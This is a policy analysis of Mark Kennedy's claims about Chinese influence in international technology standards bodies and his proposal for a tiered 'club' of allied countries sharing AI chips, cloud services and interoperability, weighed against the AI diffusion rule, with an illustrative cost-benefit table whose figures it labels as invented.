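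These posts only partly show who writes the standards. Exovera found that ISO doesn't publish the nationality of a standard's authors, so outsiders can't tell how much of an AI standard came from Chinese experts. Kennedy could be right that China has influence in this committee, but public records aren't enough to confirm it.

Chinese companies have been more visible at the ITU. Tews and Hogg say these companies promoted standards there for facial recognition and smart-city surveillance. Exovera says Chinese editors led the ITU's work on performance indicators for smart cities, which can affect how much data sharing a city treats as normal. At the 2026 conference, governments made AI standards for security and interoperability a priority for the next four years. The ITU, where China is most active, will therefore do more AI work, although companies may still prefer standards from ISO or industry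 groups.

### The dispute over how serious the threat is

People who sound the alarm point to more than committee votes. In *Stacking the Deck*, written for the Asia Society, Russel and Berger argue that Beijing combines standards work with diplomacy and exports of digital equipment, and that each strengthens the others. A country that buys Chinese networks, for example, has a reason to support the standards behind them. They believe this helps Chinese companies and spreads "cyber sovereignty", the principle that each government should control the internet within its borders. Tews and Hogg add that China held over 30% of leadership posts in the ITU's technical committees in 2021, against less than 8% for the United States. DFRLab stresses that standards take years to write, so companies may already be building to a harmful one by the time politicians notice it.

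Some warnings about China's influence go beyond the evidence. DFRLab wrote in 2025 that Chinese officials held top posts at the ITU while the United States was "barely present", without mentioning that an American ran the agency. But Sheehan and Feldgoise accept that China can gain power without breaking any rules, through patent income and through the values that engineers build into technical choices.

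But they think Washington has misread the threat. A harmful standard must first win approval from experts who can object, and companies must then choose to use it. To illustrate the second requirement, Neaher and colleagues cite France, which from the 1960s promoted its own colour television standard, mainly in its former colonies. Many countries that had adopted it later switched to a West German system that was cheaper to work with.

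Sheehan and Feldgoise also looked for evidence of cheating in 15 responses from American private-sector organisations, mostly industry associations, to a 2021 NIST inquiry about China's role. One organisation described a case of undue influence, and two others said the concern existed. Sheehan and Feldgoise admit that companies may have kept quiet for fear of trouble in China or an excessive reaction in Washington. They also cite a *Wall Street Journal* report that Chinese participants at two telecommunications meetings had instructions to vote for Huawei's proposal. Manipulation happens, but the available evidence suggests it is uncommon.

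The two sides disagree most about whether ITU standards matter if large companies ignore them. Sheehan and Feldgoise identify one way they can matter. Trade rules encourage countries to use international standards, so China could get a domestic standard through the ITU and then require foreign companies to follow it in the Chinese market. Other governments could also write ITU standards into their regulations or tenders. However, Sheehan and Feldgoise found only a few clear cases of countries becoming locked in to Chinese standards, all involving railways. Chinese experts told them that most of the agreements on standards with Belt and Road countries have "no substance".

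### Where Kennedy's claim holds

Kennedy's case is strongest for the ITU, the only body he names. China tries hard to influence the ITU's telecommunications standards, and it often sets the agenda and gets texts approved. But it does not control the agency, and opponents can stop a proposal as ambitious as New IP. China's influence there probably has little effect on products where companies can choose other standards, and more where a government makes an ITU standard compulsory.

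Kennedy's claim holds for particular subjects in ISO and the IEC, such as smart cities, but not for the organisations as a whole. The United States still runs more ISO committees than China does, including the main one on AI.

Chinese companies have real influence in 3GPP, and Huawei may have more than any other company. They have gained much of it by supplying technology that their competitors agreed to use. American companies can lose royalties and sales as a result, which is a good economic reason to care about 5G standards. But this influence is little evidence for Kennedy's larger claim that China is using the standards to control citizens.

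## Proposals for more US participation and a club of allied countries

To counter Chinese influence, Kennedy wants Americans to participate more in the existing standards bodies alongside their allies. He also wants a club of trusted countries that share technology on terms they don't offer outsiders. He has written much more about the club.

### Sending more people to the standards bodies

In *Shaping Technology Standards & Norms*, on his website, Mark Kennedy proposes working through the G7, the Quad and the OECD, and supporting companies and non-profits that take part in global forums. An outline for one of his keynotes adds AUKUS, the defence pact with Australia and Britain. These groups can agree on a common position, but someone still has to take it to bodies like ISO and 3GPP, which write the specifications that products follow. Kennedy gives no budget or number of experts for that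 work.

In a January 2025 memo, the Asia Society proposed a "Standards Alliance" of the United States, Japan, South Korea, Germany and the United Kingdom, under a senior official from NIST. The members would prepare joint proposals, coordinate their bids for leadership posts and vote together. The Asia Society also wanted federal money to help smaller American firms take part, and training programmes to produce more standards experts.

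Voting together would help the allies most where a few votes can stop a draft. Two objecting states can defeat a text at an ITU meeting on the alternative approval route, so five allies could easily block one. Passing their own texts would be harder, because any two opponents could block them. In ISO, a draft fails if more than a quarter of the votes cast are against it. If 30 countries vote, blocking a draft takes eight votes, so the five allies would need three more. NIST couldn't promise the American vote in ISO, because the private American National Standards Institute (ANSI) casts it. In 3GPP, companies hold the votes, and the alliance would leave out Sweden and Finland, the home countries of Ericsson and Nokia.

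Money for experts would help in all three bodies. In *Renewing U.S. Leadership in Standards*, a 2022 paper for the Washington think tank CSIS, Walter Copan and Kirti Gupta put NIST's spending on standards education at about $400,000 a year. Copan is a former director of NIST. Gupta was chief economist at Qualcomm, which earns royalties from standards and would gain from a stronger American effort. Still, $400,000 a year is tiny for a country that wants to lead in 5G and AI.

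The main objection to a larger government role comes from ITIF's *America's National Security Concerns Over China Shouldn't Imperil Its Leadership* (2023). ITIF argues that the United States does well because standards bodies are open and led by industry, and that security officials put this at risk when they treat Chinese participation as a threat in itself. After Huawei's export-control listing in 2019, American companies feared that working alongside Huawei in a standards body might break the law. Some withdrew, and companies outside American jurisdiction took their place. Some standards bodies moved abroad, and several Chinese firms set up parallel projects at home, many of them closed to foreigners.

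ITIF doesn't say how many companies or bodies were involved. The episode also shows the harm from a poorly drafted export rule, which is a narrower problem than government involvement in general. The Commerce Department widened its exemption for standards work in 2022 and again in 2024.

Copan and Gupta's proposals offer a reply to ITIF, which is that Washington can pay for research, training and attendance and still leave the choice of technology to the market. ITIF accepts much of this and wants the research tax credit to cover standards work, because the expert who submits a good early draft often sets the course of the negotiation. Joint voting is harder to defend, because if Washington told delegates how to vote on a technical design, it would be doing what Americans accuse Beijing of doing, and other countries' engineers would have less reason to trust American proposals.

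### US policy since 2023

The Biden administration took the supporting approach in its national standards strategy of May 2023. It called for more research funding, wider participation, better training and efforts to defend open procedures, while leaving industry to lead.

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 included countering Chinese influence in international bodies, but the Atlantic Council reports that the administration's international work has since focused mainly on selling American AI. Also in July, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to create the American AI Exports Program. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes the Export of American AI Technologies* (2025), the program supports "full-stack" packages that run from hardware and data systems to models, security and applications. Mondaq's *White House Pursues Multilateral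 Approach to AI Leadership Amid Trade Negotiations* reported that Commerce launched the program in October and asked the public for advice, including on international standard-setting.

Kennedy replied in December with *America AI Exports Program Comments* (Kennedy, 2025), in which he answers the question on technical standards in a single sentence. He would advance standards through "deployable architectures" that the government builds into procurement, financing and technical assistance, and he mentions no standards body. He had been blunter earlier that month, writing "Standards matter — but infrastructure wins" in *Building an AI Stack the World Wants to Choose* (Kennedy, 2025).

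By then Kennedy and the administration both saw sales as the main route to influence, although sales don't counter a rival's proposal in a standards committee. Laurie Locascio, the head of ANSI, was the guest at CSIS's *Standards and Statecraft* in October 2026 and was billed as arguing that American leadership in standards requires "playing the long game".

### Interoperability as a club good

Kennedy described the club in the essay that NYU DRI published in October 2025. A club good, such as a subscription television channel, is something that many users can share without using it up, but that can be withheld from outsiders. Kennedy worries that unconditional openness lets authoritarian states use democracies' markets, data and technology while keeping their own systems closed. He would therefore reserve interoperability, the ability of systems to work together, for countries that accept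 certain rules.

Club members would recognise one another's privacy rules and AI certificates, let data move between services and share standards for secure cloud computing. To join, a country would have to offer the same openness in return, act transparently and follow the club's rules.

The incentive to join is access to advanced chips, large-scale cloud computing, frontier AI models and business software. Kennedy calls these "chokepoints" because the United States and its partners dominate them. He would grant access in tiers, with more for countries that commit to the rules on privacy, AI safety testing, cloud security and export controls. He expects membership to become "a competitive necessity".

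The club would build on existing schemes such as the Global CBPR Forum, which certifies that companies protect personal data when they send it across borders, and the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement, a trade pact whose members include Singapore, New Zealand and Chile. Kennedy thinks such schemes don't reward members enough and have no way to exclude outsiders.

Interoperability differs from most club goods, such as a shared swimming pool, because a network usually becomes more useful with each new member instead of more crowded. Existing members therefore also lose something when they turn a country away, whether or not it poses a security risk.

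### How the idea developed

On his website, Mark Kennedy describes trusted technology alliances as coalitions that align technical standards, coordinate export controls and buy technology together. His fullest early account is an April 2025 speech at Harvard, *AI Diplomacy in a Divided World* (Kennedy, 2025), which called for deeper partnerships with Europe, Japan and South Korea, and closer ties with India, Vietnam, Brazil and Kenya. He complained that only 18 countries had unrestricted access to American chips and asked for clear ways for others to "earn access". The October essay gave as much attention to excluding countries as to admitting them, whereas the speech was mostly about admitting more.

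The next month he extended the idea to companies. *Engineering Trust in a Divided Digital World* (Kennedy, 2025) describes a network of nations and firms that use allied certificates as "passports for participation". The certificates would cover such things as a program's list of components and the digital signature on its code. Export controls would mark the network's outer boundary. Two weeks later, in the speech *Today's Front Line of Freedom Is Digital*, Kennedy (2025) compared the club to NATO, although his club would have several tiers, whereas NATO promises all its members the same defence.

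In his December comments to the Commerce Department, Kennedy turned part of this into policy advice, supporting a "trusted partner" framework with faster export licences and priority for financing. But he also wanted a modular stack whose parts a buyer could replace, and he listed "preventing chokepoints" among the government's proper goals. That weakens the incentive in the October essay, because a country that can easily replace an American cloud service has less to fear from losing its place in the club.

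India is a difficult case for the club. After a border crisis with China in 2020, it kept Huawei out of its 5G networks by requiring operators to buy from trusted vendors. In *The AI Systems Race Runs Through India*, Kennedy (2026) praises India for doing so without "aligning itself with any bloc". American cloud companies have still committed tens of billions of dollars to the country. India has therefore met one likely condition of membership for its own reasons, and already has much of the benefit without joining. If it rejected the club's export-control rules, Washington would have to make an exception or cut access for a country Kennedy calls the world's most important proving ground.

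Opening a roundtable on allied AI in June 2026, Kennedy addressed the fears of possible members of an allied club. In *Trusted Interdependence and Operational Sovereignty*, he treats worries about foreign "kill switches" as legitimate, but warns that democracies would lose scale if each built its own stack (Kennedy, 2026). Rasser (2026) reports in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that two of America's most capable AI models went offline worldwide for 18 days that same month because of the US government. The outage gives other governments an actual example to consider when deciding whether to depend on American models.

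### When a country would join

Suppose a country can buy either the American stack as a club member or a Chinese stack with no conditions. The figures below are invented and are in millions of dollars a year.

| | American stack, as a member | Chinese stack now | Chinese stack after it improves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to the country | 1,000 | 600 | 700 |
| Price | 600 | 400 | 400 |
| Cost of compliance | 150 | 0 | 0 |
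| Net benefit | 250 | 200 | 300 |

Compliance includes certification, enforcing export controls and replacing network equipment that the club doesn't trust. At first the country joins the club, because membership leaves it 50 million better off. When the value of the Chinese stack rises to 700 million, the country stays out. Its choice changes at 650 million, so it can choose the Chinese stack while that stack is still much worse than the American one.

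Washington could raise that point to 750 million with a subsidy of 100 million a year. The club could get the same result by letting the country keep its old Chinese network equipment, if that cut compliance costs by 100 million. Kennedy and Jeffrey Kucik, a WISC fellow, favour some flexibility of this kind. They warn in *From Architecture to Execution* (Kennedy and Kucik, 2026) that large regions may turn to other suppliers if the United States insists on completely trusted infrastructure. But the old equipment would still pose some security risks.

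Fear of being cut off has the opposite effect. If the country sees a 10% chance each year of an American shutdown that would cost it 1,000 million, the expected loss is 100 million a year. This lowers the value of membership to 150 million, less than the Chinese stack offers even before it improves. Chinese suppliers could also cut the country off, so the comparison depends on the difference between the two risks.

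The gap between the American and Chinese stacks is hard to measure. CNAS (2025), another Washington think tank, saw a "narrow window" for American exports while China's advanced chips went mainly to its home market. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* argues that the outcome depends on whether frontier models extend their lead or open models and fast followers stay competitive. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* warns that a focus on chips, cloud and frontier models makes the United States look stronger than it is, because China is stronger in other parts of the stack.

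Kennedy has since weakened the case for using frontier technology to attract members. In *America Just Entered the AI Systems Race*, Kennedy (2026) writes that most countries don't need the most advanced model, and that adoption in emerging markets will depend on cheaper and open-weight models. China already competes well in those products. Frontier technology, the club's strongest incentive, may therefore matter least to the countries he most wants to win over.

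### What a club can withhold

A club of allied countries can't easily withhold a published standard from China. Anyone can download 3GPP's specifications or buy a standard from ISO, so Chinese engineers can build products that work with everyone else's. Patent owners could try to refuse licences, but the standards bodies' fair-licensing rules discourage that.

Certification is easier to restrict. Members could refuse to recognise tests from laboratories outside the club, which would keep a product off their markets even if it worked well. They can also refuse to sell chips, though enforcement is imperfect. Feith (2026) told a Senate committee that recent reports of smuggling and loopholes suggested "vast quantities" of the most advanced American AI technology had reached China.

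Access to cloud services and closed AI models is even easier to restrict, since the provider runs them and can disconnect a customer. That control also creates the fear of a kill switch. In the Harvard speech, Kennedy wanted America to explore a trusted open model as an answer to China's DeepSeek. A club could not reserve such a model for its members, because anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can keep using it.

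Interoperability, as Kennedy uses the term, is at best partly a club good, because members could control legal recognition and access to some products but could not keep the technical knowledge to themselves.

### Tiers and the AI diffusion rule

The United States had already designed something close to tiered access. In its last days in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which divided countries into three groups. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains that 18 allies could buy advanced chips almost freely, while countries under an arms embargo, such as China and Russia, could buy none. Most others faced caps, which could rise if suppliers met security standards or a government reached an understanding with Washington. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the rule as partly leverage, since it encouraged governments to adopt American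 technology standards in exchange for chips.

Kennedy attacked the rule within weeks in *America's AI Strategy* (2025). The rule placed 22 NATO members in the middle tier and gave India the same quota as Tuvalu. American cloud companies had to keep at least half their computing power in the United States and could place no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country. Kennedy thought such limits would push undecided countries towards Chinese suppliers. The rule angered allies including Poland and Israel, according to Steptoe's *The Diffusion Rule Is Retired but AI Remains in Geopolitical Crosshairs*. The Trump administration scrapped it in May 2025.

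Kennedy's position is less contradictory than it looks. He objected to the caps and to the lack of any way for countries to move up, but he wanted to keep licensing and let countries earn trusted status. A club with clear entry conditions would address the second objection.

His advice to sell to as many nations as possible, which dates from the "Ten Steps", is harder to reconcile with tiered access. Suppose the invented country could buy a slightly limited American stack without joining. The stack would be worth 900 million to it and have the same price of 600 million. With no compliance costs, the country would gain 300 million, compared with 250 million as a member, so it would stay out. Tiers give countries a reason to join only if outsiders get a noticeably worse deal, but a worse deal leads some outsiders to choose China.

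The trusted-partner framework is a workable compromise. Outsiders could still buy most American products, and members would get quicker licences and cheaper finance. Those rewards are too small to make a reluctant government change its privacy law, but they might persuade one that already agrees with most of the rules.

### The effect on the global standards bodies

A club that wrote its own technical standards would compete with the bodies Kennedy wants America to lead. China would have good reason to do the same, as some of its companies did after the Huawei listing. Copan and Gupta warn that companies would lose economies of scale if they had to meet separate national standards. Members could also face a challenge at the World Trade Organization if a club rule departed from an existing international standard, unless they could justify the rule on security grounds.

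The club could avoid most of this by using existing standards and adding only certification. For example, it could require AI suppliers to have their AI management certified to ISO/IEC 42001 by an auditor that members trust. America would still have to win its arguments in ISO, perhaps with more allies ready to help.

Kennedy doesn't choose between these designs. At Harvard he said the technology world was already splitting, and he cited former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo's view that countries can no longer fully participate in both the American and Chinese systems. That is more accurate for chips and cloud services than for mobile standards, where Huawei and Qualcomm still write specifications together.

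### The questions Kennedy leaves open

Kennedy calls the club "not a finished blueprint". He asks whether it should admit only established democracies or also emerging economies willing to follow its rules, how many tiers it should have and how a country would move up. He also asks how members could stop sensitive technology from leaking without making their export controls too broad. At a WISC roundtable on the American stack in early 2026, attendees were still asking which commitments would define participation.

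Kennedy also asks who would write and update the rules. His October essay suggests modular agreements, a permanent secretariat or a rotating group. In December, however, he told the Commerce Department that allied components should meet "U.S.-defined standards". Allies may accept that as a condition of an American export package, but they are less likely to accept it in a club they are supposed to govern together.

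The hardest question is how the club would work with the EU "without forcing uniformity". The conditions of entry cover privacy and AI testing, among other things, and the EU has its own laws on both. If the club accepts those laws as good enough, American companies must still follow the European rules that Kennedy complains about. If it doesn't, EU governments would have to change their laws to reach the top tier, or accept less access than other American allies get.
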